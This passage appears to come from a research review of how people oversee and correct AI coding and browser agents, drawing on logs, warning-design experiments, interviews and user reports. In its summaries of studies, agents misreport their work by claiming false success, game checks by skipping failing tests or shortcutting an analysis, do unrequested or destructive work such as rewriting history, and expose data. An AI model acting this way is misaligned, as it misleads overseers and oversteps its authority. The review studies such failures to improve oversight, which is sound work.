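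Security flaws are usually much harder to see, because a program can run perfectly well with them. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each commit and compared three ways of working.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New flaws per 1,000 lines | Flaws fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Both | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
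| The agent, at least 99% of it | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Code written almost entirely by agents had more than three times as many new flaws per line as code written jointly, but users pushed back about equally often in all three cases. This pattern would fit users correcting visible problems regardless of who wrote the code, but missing many silent ones.

This evidence is still only suggestive. Developers may let the agent write everything in the kinds of projects where flaws are more common, such as web applications that handle user input. The agent may also introduce more flaws to begin with, so more would remain even if people caught the same proportion. The scanner recognises only certain patterns, and some of its warnings may be false. The counts of pushback also don't show whether any of it concerned security. To connect the corrections to the flaws, someone would have to check whether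 users who wrote more small corrections left more flaws in comparable code.

The logs also show people correcting the agent's work without instructing it. Someone may delete a faulty function by hand and never mention it in the conversation. In sessions where the agent contributed code, people discarded 29.8% of the lines it wrote before committing. When the agent wrote almost all the code, they discarded slightly less, 26.7%. Baumann and colleagues note that people may keep more of the agent's code in those sessions because it suits them better or because they examine it less.

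### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at what developers objected to. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, including 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' dataset, so the two studies aren't independent. A model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

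An episode could belong to more than one type. The table gives the shares overall, for agents in a code editor, and for agents in a terminal.

| Type of error | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming success | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
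| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did work nobody had requested | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or used a wrong path | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Developers correct deep errors as well as shallow ones. A wrong diagnosis is often deep, because the agent builds its repair on it. In one example, an agent kept trying to fix how a program started up when the fault was in a file path. Misreading a request can be equally deep, as when an agent built a page that scrolls endlessly although the developer wanted numbered pages. But both errors eventually led to something the developer could see. The study can't show how many wrong diagnoses produced a plausible result that nobody questioned.

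Developers objected to faulty code nearly three times as often in an editor as in a terminal, perhaps partly because an editor puts the code in front of them. When Tang and colleagues used only sessions from one data source, the gap was smaller but still large, at 22.9% in an editor and 11.7% in a terminal. The two settings also involve different agents and tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences in which errors occurred rather than in which ones people noticed.

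Fixing one instance of an error may leave its cause in place. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Tang and colleagues suggest that some problems recur until someone fixes their cause. Difficult projects and developers who complain readily would produce the same pattern even if every correction worked.

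### Undoing the work or asking the agent to

Rollback is the hardest of the five channels to study in these logs, because people can undo changes without leaving a message. The clearest evidence comes from episodes in which the developer took over by reverting, patching or finishing the work. Developers did this most often when the agent had done work nobody requested (13.33%, compared with 5.52% across all types). Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing what the agent should reverse.

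This would be a direct example of the effort of expressing a correction affecting which channel developers choose, but there are few cases. The researchers recorded who resolved an episode only when the conversation showed a resolution, as it did in 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes. If unrequested work was visibly resolved about as often as other types, the 13.33% represents only around 20 takeovers. Some of these developers may have patched the code instead of undoing it, and others may have taken over because they expected the agent to exceed its instructions again.

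Among the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5% and without pushback in 3.0%. It corrected itself in 20.2% of cases when it had run a malformed command or used a wrong path, which usually produces an error message at once. The most visible errors therefore need the least human attention, and as agents get better at handling them, more of the errors left for people may be ones that produce no message.

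Most of the errors that developers reported would have been easy to reverse. About 90.5% took up effort or damaged trust without harming the system, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to undo. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as a rewritten project history or deleted uncommitted work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, where a file rollback wouldn't have helped.

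People also seem to undo mainly recent work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a one-command undo, and reports that users rarely need to undo anything older than about the last dozen operations. The paper gives no counts, and users would normally use version control to undo older changes. But the observation fits the prediction that people are less likely to return to an early error once a lot of later work depends on it.

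### People who share a browser with an agent

Coding agents are unusually easy to oversee because people can run the code. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday web tasks instead. Its dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 tasks from 20 people, who each did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choice with an agent in their browser. Participants could pause the agent at any point, act on the page themselves and then let it continue.

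Guo and colleagues report that people took 21.6% of the actions in the standard tasks and 16.1% in the tasks they chose themselves. The study's figures are not quite consistent, because the totals of 1,476 human and 2,748 agent actions put the human share at 35%, while the average number of steps per task implies about 16%. The study is therefore more useful for learning how people intervened than exactly how much.

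The participants fell into four groups.

- "Hands-off" users almost never intervened.
- "Hands-on" users intervened often, usually fairly late, and regularly passed control back and forth.
- "Collaborative" users intervened selectively and earlier, and consistently returned control to the agent.
- "Takeover" users intervened seldom and late, and then usually finished the task themselves.

The researchers set their clustering method to find four groups among only 20 people, so a larger study might well find a different number. The groups show why an average rate of intervention can mislead. Two people may each step in once, one to redirect the agent early and the other to give up on it near the end.

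People intervened to correct errors, such as clicking on the wrong item or repeating a useless action. They also intervened to express preferences, some of which, such as the brand of toothpaste, they thought of only after seeing what the agent was doing. On difficult pages, they solved captchas and operated awkward menus for the agent. Some people took over before the agent could make a mistake, especially one that would be impossible to undo.

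Nearly all of these problems are visible on the page, partly because the tasks averaged only seven to nine steps, so an early assumption had little time to cause damage. Guo and colleagues also didn't compare how many errors remained in the four groups' results. A hands-off user may have had an agent that worked well, or may have missed errors that a hands-on user would have caught.

### Errors that nobody mentions

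Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how many failures a record of complaints leaves out. They used a model to search 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for failures, and it found them in 62,557. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the failure was visible in the user's reaction, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

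Users may still have noticed a failure that is "invisible" in this sense. The most common kind was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ended abruptly without explanation. Some users may have left because they immediately noticed the mistake. Others may have believed a wrong answer, as in what Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap". Both cases look the same in the record.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so those logs could not contain a complaint about the answer. In the longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. The great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user ever replied to the new answers.

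The 79% figure shouldn't be applied to agents, because the study looked at chats, and software development was the field most strongly associated with visible failures, perhaps because programmers can test what they get. The study better supports the general point that counting complaints can miss most failures.

The share of failures that a count of complaints misses depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof rated how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. The most skilled users had a failure in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least skilled, the figures were 24% and 12%. Visible failures thus occurred in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'. Counting only complaints would make failures seem thirteen times as common for the most skilled users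 as for the least skilled, when they were less than three times as common.

Skilled users also took on harder tasks, which explains some of their failures. And the comparison is partly circular, because the model rated people's skill on habits such as refining requests and examining answers critically, so someone who objected to a mistake was more likely to count as skilled. Even so, a rise in logged corrections could mean that the AI had become worse, that its users had become more attentive, or that they were attempting more.

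People who give up are especially easy to miss in usage logs. In its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that 19% of the novice sessions that ran into trouble ended in failure without any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Baumann and colleagues have no logs of sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, because those sessions never reach the public repository. They calculate that the average success score would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100 if such sessions made up a fifth of the total and scored zero.

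## Friction and override rates in earlier systems

Usage logs from AI agents seldom show what people would do if correcting an agent took more or less effort. Browsers, hospital prescribing systems and risk scores have been in use for longer, and in several of them designers changed how much work it took to override the software's advice.

### Two meanings of override

In most of this older research, "overriding" means almost the opposite of what it means for agents. Someone who overrides a browser warning goes ahead with their own action and opens the page, while someone who overrides an agent stops or replaces the agent's action. Making a warning harder to override therefore discourages people from opening the page, but making an agent harder to override discourages them from correcting it.

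| System | Whose action is at stake | What an override does | Likely effect of making overrides harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser warning | The user's | Opens the page despite the warning | Fewer visits to dangerous pages, and to harmless ones |
| Prescribing alert | The clinician's | Places the order despite the alert | Fewer risky orders, and delays to necessary ones |
| Child-welfare risk score | The call worker's, with a recommendation from software | Sets the recommendation aside | More decisions that follow the software, right or wrong |
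| AI agent | The agent's | Stops or replaces the action | More of the agent's actions go ahead, right or wrong |

Clicking through a browser warning is thus more like approving an agent's command than refusing it. The closest match for a browser's click-through rate (the share of warnings that users override) is the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve.

### Extra clicks on browser warnings

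In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Malware warnings are for pages that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings are for pages that trick people into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the genuine site. Sometimes an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the owner has set up the site badly. The two browsers required different numbers of clicks to override each kind of warning.

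| Warning | Clicks in Firefox | Click-through rate in Firefox | Clicks in Chrome | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1 | 7.2% | 2 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 1 | 9.1% | 2 | 18.0% |
| SSL | 3 | 33.0% | 1 | 70.2% |

The two extra clicks that Firefox required for SSL warnings may not be why its users overrode them about half as often as Chrome users did. Chrome required more clicks than Firefox for the other two kinds of warning, and its users still overrode them more often. Also, about 85% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning went on to make the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change their minds.

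They also discuss other reasons for the SSL gap. Chrome didn't let users override warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so the warnings they could override came from less sensitive sites. This might explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, and the two browsers may have had different kinds of users.

Firefox also remembered an override permanently by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one badly configured site and visits a second one nine times. This user overrides one warning out of two in Firefox, or 50%, and nine out of ten in Chrome, or 90%.

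In a field experiment, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues separated the effect of the warning's design from the effects of the browser and its users by showing randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). The copy reduced the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. It took two clicks to bypass, and 98% of people who made the first also made the second. The researchers concluded that a very simple extra step may not deter people much.

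However, the 98% figure excludes anyone who left without seeing the button for opening the page. That button appeared only after a click on "I Understand the Risks". The experiment had no version of the copy with the button visible from the start, so hiding it may have caused part of the 12-point drop.

A later redesign makes this more plausible. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues put the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced" and gave the safe choice a bright blue button. Users heeded 58.3% of these warnings, up from 30.9% of the old ones. The new wording alone raised the rate only to 32.1%, so most of the increase came from the layout. The redesign changed several visual features at once, but the researchers believe hiding the link helped, partly because finding it takes effort and partly because people assume a hidden choice isn't recommended.

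An extra click may therefore matter more because it affects what people see before they decide than because it takes a second. If that holds for agents, users might neglect a rollback command inside a menu even though it takes only a moment to run.

### Effort that makes people read

Extra effort seems to work better when it draws attention to the information a person needs. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), people recruited to review online games visited a site that seemed to require a Microsoft plugin. In the suspicious version, the installation window listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft".

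In one experiment, some people saw an ordinary window asking whether to install a plugin. Others could refuse at once, but before installing it they had to do something such as retype the publisher's name, move the mouse across the name or wait while its letters appeared. The researchers' preferred designs reduced the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half.

In another experiment, people answered the same window many times before one field changed to show information they needed. Those who saw the preferred designs were two to three times as likely to notice the change the first time. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the amount of repetition. More repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third with an ordinary window, but didn't reduce it with the two designs that made people interact with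 the changed text.

Retyping a name takes much longer than clicking, but it makes the person read the name. An extra click adds work without helping anyone notice anything. But retyping only helps if the designer knows in advance where the problem will appear. In the Lisbon example, an administrator who had to retype "21 May" before approving the flight would probably catch the wrong date. Retyping "€210" before approving the hotel would draw attention to the price but not to the €120 limit, which isn't in the prompt.

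### Warnings that keep coming back

Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, tested how long a browser should store a user's decision to override an SSL warning. They randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies and recorded 1.6 million warnings. Users heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome cleared overrides at the end of each browsing session and 75% when it kept them for three months. The steps needed to override a warning were the same under all six policies.

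A longer memory setting can raise the percentage of warnings that users heed even if they pay no more attention to them. Suppose that users with the shortest memory setting heed 56 of every 100 warnings and override 44. If a longer memory removes 25 of the 44 as repeats, users heed 56 of the remaining 75, or about 75%. Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer false alarms will make people take warnings more seriously over time, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the removal of repeats.

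Remembering overrides for longer also preserved more decisions that people might have wanted to change. The "regret rate" measures how often people who had once overridden a warning heeded it when it appeared again. It rose from 16% with the session policy to 26% with the three-month policy. Chrome adopted a one-week memory as a compromise, with 70% of warnings heeded and a regret rate of 21% in the experiment. Rules that approve an agent's commands in advance involve the same tradeoff, because a rule that never expires spares people repeated prompts but also removes the chance to reconsider when prompted.

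Other evidence on repetition is mixed. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users overrode the most common SSL error 82% of the time, and did so faster than for expired certificates, a less common error that they overrode 57% of the time. This could be due to fatigue, or to people recognising a familiar site and knowing that the warning was harmless. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about warnings they had just seen. Users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings. These reasons varied with the situation, and no single problem, such as habit, dominated.

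### Alerts about prescriptions

Hospital software alerts clinicians to possible problems with a drug order, such as an allergy or a bad interaction between two drugs. Clinicians can override the alert and place the order anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

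Many of those overrides were sensible. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, or may plan to monitor the patient closely. In many of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or other reviewers later judged whether overrides were appropriate. The table gives results from one outpatient study in the review. The last column combines the other two.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
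|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but made more than ten times as many inappropriate overrides of the kidney alerts. As with agent commands, the override rate is therefore a poor measure of missed errors unless someone also checks the individual decisions.

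*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals, where prescriptions for 5.1 million medications triggered 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, there were 323 alerts per 100 medications ordered. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts, with no reason recorded for 37.7%.

According to several studies cited by Poly and colleagues, clinicians override alerts inappropriately partly because they see frequent, repetitive alerts of little clinical value. But clinicians have often already considered a repeated alert and rejected it for good reason. A high override rate for repeated alerts could therefore result from less careful reading, memory of the earlier decision, or both.

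Hospitals can also make alerts much harder to override. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which usually requires only an acknowledgement, from a hard stop, which blocks the order or requires a substantial step such as consulting a pharmacist. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic combination that can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this alert or to usual practice.

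The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. Strong friction changed what clinicians did, although they still reordered the drug after 43% of the nearly hard stops.

The trial ended early because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed. None of them came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the stronger alert added about 85. That is roughly one known delay for every 21 extra desired responses. Whether this was worthwhile also depends on how many dangerous interactions the alert prevented, but the trial's main outcome measured only prescribing.

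Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that most studies did not meet its quality criteria. Only two of its 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join.

### Overriding a wrong risk score

Screening reports of child maltreatment is closer to supervising an AI agent. Software calculates a risk score for each report, and a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate. The worker overrides the software by deciding against its recommendation.

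*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline where some of the displayed scores were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. If staff had simply taken the easiest option, they would have followed the recommendation whether or not the score was right.

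Staff could do better partly because they had information besides the score. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, the software miscalculated some inputs about earlier contact with child-welfare services, but call workers could see the correct information in the agency's data systems. They could also draw on their experience and other information, and sometimes selected a case for investigation despite a low score.

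The inspection rule fits this result better than a simple preference for least effort. The possible harm from ignoring a child in danger is so large that the effort of talking to a supervisor hardly matters. Noticing a problem also took only moderate effort, because the correct information was available.

But the result doesn't show that the approval requirement had no effect. Suppose that without it, staff would override 60% of wrong scores and 30% of right ones, and that the requirement deters a third of those overrides. Staff would then override 40% of wrong scores and 20% of right ones. They would still override wrong scores twice as often as right ones, but they would follow 60 of every 100 wrong scores instead of 40. To measure this loss, someone would have to compare similar cases with and without the requirement.

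### When mistakes are easy to undo

Making actions take more time or effort, or making mistakes harder to fix, can also change how people think before they act. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, tested the prediction that people plan more when each action in solving a problem takes more time or effort. Their three experiments examined delays that lock people out of the interface and the difficulty of recovering from errors. In related experiments, including O'Hara and Payne's own from 1998, people solving simple puzzles planned more when a move took several key presses instead of one. When a move took only one, they tended to react to whatever was on the screen.

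*A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971) suggests that waiting can improve the result if the wait isn't too long. Twenty people solved a planning problem on JOSS, an early interactive computing system. After each set of results, the system locked twelve of them out for a while. Those who waited five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users. With so few people, the best length of the wait is very uncertain.

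These experiments imply a drawback of easy undo. People have a reason to check before they act when a mistake takes a long time to reverse, but if they can reverse it with one click, it is often quicker to act first and look at the result. This is sensible for visible errors, because people will see and undo them. But a careful check beforehand might also have caught silent errors, which stay uncorrected because nobody notices them.

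Suppose an administrator needs 60 seconds to read an agent's plan, and reading it reveals any error. The plan has a 30% chance of leading to a visible error and a separate 10% chance of containing a silent one, which would waste 600 seconds. The administrator thinks the chance of a silent error is only 2%. The table shows how many seconds reading the plan saves on average, before subtracting the reading time.

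| Time to recover from a visible error | Saving the administrator expects | Actual saving | Does the administrator read the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 seconds | 75 + 12 = 87 | 75 + 60 = 135 | Yes |
| 50 seconds | 15 + 12 = 27 | 15 + 60 = 75 | No |

When recovery is slow, the administrator spends 60 seconds reading the plan. When recovery is fast, the administrator skips the plan and loses an average of 75 seconds, 15 on visible errors and 60 on silent ones, so the easier rollback leaves the administrator slightly worse off.

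Easy undo does harm here only because the administrator underestimates the chance of a silent error. An administrator who knew the true chance would read the plan in both cases. If there were no silent errors, easy undo would reduce the average loss from 60 seconds to 15. A tool that saves this much time on ordinary mistakes can be worth having even if it occasionally lets a silent error through.

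Easy undo might also help people find errors, because they can try something and compare the results. The AGDebugger and Cocoa experiments don't settle whether it does. Nor do the puzzle experiments, because puzzle solvers choose every move themselves, whereas an agent produces its plan without any effort from the supervisor. If rollback is laborious, a supervisor might read that plan more carefully, or might just accept a poor result.

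### Making people think first

Designers can also encourage people to think more carefully without making mistakes harder to undo. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) examined "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think analytically before they accept an AI system's advice. For example, a system might ask for the person's own answer before it shows its recommendation.

These features significantly reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, compared with showing an explanation next to the recommendation. But the experiment also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. The features may therefore help least with people who are reluctant to inspect an agent's work, and those people may also be the first to turn them off.

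Another approach is to make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the benefits of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. Someone who engages may do the task alone or verify the AI's answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. An explanation won't reduce overreliance if reading it takes as much work as doing the task. Overreliance should fall if the explanation makes a hard check much easier, or if the benefit of a right answer is large enough.

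This account is close to the inspection rule, and it offers one reason why earlier experiments with explanations were often disappointing. It also suggests testing any summary of an agent's work by whether it makes the result quicker to verify. A fluent summary of thirty steps doesn't help much if the administrator still has to open the trace to find out whose travel allowance the agent used.

### What code reviewers find

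Evidence about shallow corrections also comes from code review, in which programmers read one another's changes before accepting them. Mantyla and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% of the defects didn't affect the program's visible behaviour, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and change.

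Later work found much the same pattern. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes made during reviews in two projects and found about three maintainability changes for every functional one. Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft and reported that finding defects was still the main reason for reviews, but that reviews were less about defects than people expected.

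Reviewers may comment on names and layout because these take less effort to judge than whether a program works. But the ratio of maintainability problems to functional ones in their reports could also come from the code itself. Mantyla's wider research describes reviews that followed light functional testing, which would already have removed many functional defects. Suppose 300 maintainability problems and 100 functional ones remain, and reviewers find half of each. They report 150 and 50, a ratio of three to one. If 300 of each remain, but reviewers find half of the maintainability problems and a sixth of the functional ones, they report the same numbers. Only the second case shows a bias, so a list of the defects that reviewers found isn't enough to establish one.

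Maintainability problems range from a badly chosen name to flaws that require the author to rethink the whole solution. The program can run normally and pass its tests despite these problems, but reviewers can spot them by reading the code, without working out what it would do with unusual input. Code review may therefore favour problems that people can recognise by reading, including some that run deep and don't make the program fail.

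Automatic tools can take over part of code review. *What are code reviews really good for?*, a blog post about research on seven open-source projects, quotes the finding that tools could accurately detect 38% of the defects. If tools handled those first, reviewers would have more time for the rest, though they might not spend it on the harder problems.

### What carries over to agents

The research on warnings applies most directly to approval prompts. Adding a second click to "Approve" would probably do little, while asking the person to interact with an important detail, such as the recipient of a payment, might help even after many repetitions. But at 0.28 seconds per key press, retyping 20 characters takes 5.6 seconds. Doing so at all 30 prompts in the earlier travel example would take 168 of the administrator's 180 seconds, so it makes sense only for a few consequential actions.

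Those actions could also justify something closer to a hard stop. The prescribing trial suggests that this would cause delays, which are usually less serious for a hotel booking than for a patient. An agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer, but users who find this annoying can often approve such actions in advance.

Prompts may also need to raise fewer false alarms. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings that Akhawe and Felt studied concerned real threats, and users overrode only 7% to 23% of them. SSL warnings were more often false alarms, and users overrode 33% to 70% of them. Most of an agent's permission prompts concern harmless commands, and users approve 97% of them. The comparison is imperfect because the dangers and the people differ, but it fits the inspection rule's prediction that people look more carefully when they are more likely to find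 a problem.

The child-welfare result is harder to apply to agents. Call workers had information that didn't come from the risk score, whereas an agent's supervisor often has only the agent's summary and trace. The administrator could contradict the agent about the Lisbon budget after looking up the junior colleague's limit in the company's records. Without such a source, a supervisor may have no reason to object, even if objecting takes a single click.

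Older systems also mostly involve one decision at a time, such as whether to open a page or order a drug. Research on warnings can help designers get people to read an agent's prompts, but it offers little guidance on getting people to question an assumption that the prompts don't show.

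## Interviews, user accounts and incidents

Usage logs show which channel people used but seldom why. Interviews can supply the reasons. They also cover work that logs don't record, such as giving the agent a smaller task so there is less to check.

### What developers find tiring

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents professionally, 12 of them daily. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

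Developers set limits on the agent before using any of the five correction channels. They write standing instructions, forbid certain code libraries or list things the agent must never delete. To do this well, they have to anticipate failures with little information about how the agent works. Several felt they had little control even with these settings. One developer called the instruction file their most important asset and kept improving it, while another just used the default mode.

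In joint planning, developers use plan edits and free text to revise a draft plan with the agent and divide the work into small pieces that they can test separately. They do this mainly to reduce reviewing and repairs later. They find it tiring to put their requirements into words. They don't know in advance how much detail the agent needs, and one developer found it hard to compose a coherent prompt in the about 15 seconds they spent on it. Another sometimes gave up explaining and wrote the crucial piece of code instead. The earlier estimates of typing time don't include any of this effort.

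Developers who watch the agent can pause or correct it during the run, but these developers rarely watched. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the others skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too small to need watching, since many took the agent a minute or less. In the survey of developers mentioned earlier, more than half said they watched, so the habit may depend on the task or on how researchers ask about it.

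The developers also doubted that corrections during a run would work. One said that giving a straying agent new information doesn't get it back on track, so they stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Pausing the agent takes one key press, but correcting it this way means rewriting the prompt and having the agent redo all of its work.

After reviewing the result, developers make free-text corrections and edit by hand. Reviewing is tiring partly because they don't know code they didn't write. One developer spent quite some time just changing a font size. Corrections also create more to review, because the agent may change other parts of the code while fixing the fault.

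Suppose that reviewing the code takes ten minutes and writing a correction takes one. A developer who reports three faults one at a time, and reviews the code again after each correction, spends 33 minutes. Reporting all three in one message and reviewing once takes 13. Even if writing took no time, the totals would be 30 and 10. A small correction is therefore quick only if the developer skips the review that follows it, and a developer who never skips that review has good reason to leave trivial faults alone.

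### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers take when reviewing an agent's work. They treat passed tests as proof, assume that the agent followed its plan, skim its summaries and changes, and trust it in areas they don't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

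These shortcuts save a lot of time and probably catch many visible errors. None of them would reveal the wrong budget in the Lisbon example, because the plan and summary both look right and a second agent that opened the same profile would agree with the first.

The interviews give reasons why people avoid a channel, but they can't show how many people do. The four stages partly reflect the interview questions, which covered what developers did before, during and after a run. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the cost of running agents mattered little to most of them. Someone who pays for each run might be less willing to stop an agent and start over.

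### A right answer from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The laboratory team tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine research tasks. It examines their outputs and traces afterwards rather than watching them live.

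In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result was within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

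Finding out that the agent hadn't averaged each fly first took a review of the whole procedure, although telling it to do so would take only one sentence. The error was silent even though the team had a correct answer to compare with, which a scientist working on a new question wouldn't have.

Some checks are much quicker. For another task, in which the agent labels when a fly's leg is on the ground, the lead researcher looks at a plot of the left and right front legs. They should alternate when a fly walks, so a glance can show that the agent has plotted the wrong data. But this check would miss another error the researcher described. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate on the plot, and the code runs without an error message.

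The team also debated how much of the method to explain in the prompt. A detailed prompt can prevent such errors, but the scientist then has to do much of the thinking in advance. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt than with a detailed one, but the run was cheaper.

Passi and Singh suggest that people who supervise agents have many ways to intervene but few good ways to notice errors because companies often find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of what the agent did. If that is right, oversight could focus on shallow errors because of what companies build, whatever users would prefer. Passi and Singh base their explanation on the products they have observed and didn't measure how common the imbalance is.

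### What users report and what they forget

Mittal and colleagues studied how agents fail their users by collecting 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted 120 posts about failures by hand, then had a language model look for kinds of failure they had missed, until it found no more. They ended up with 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. They left out cases where the agent wasn't capable enough, such as failing to solve a coding problem, because they were interested in how agents carry out the work people give them.

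A language model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. When the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 95 posts, about 95% of its labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running on, wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% | The agent keeps working without making progress |
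| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | The agent does something other than the plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | The agent reports updating 15 files but has missed one |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent rewrites a text when the user wanted only advice |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | The agent gives a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
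| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | The agent skips failing tests so that the run passes |

Departures from the expected course, including departures from approved plans, made up 11.5% of all reported failures. They are a problem for developers who treat the plan as a record of what the agent did. This share doesn't measure how often agents depart from plans, because nobody counted the runs that went well.

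The study with 73 experienced users shows that such reports leave out many failures. Before seeing any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types. When participants then read scenarios, every type was familiar to at least one of them from experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier. How often a type of failure appeared on Reddit was also practically unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

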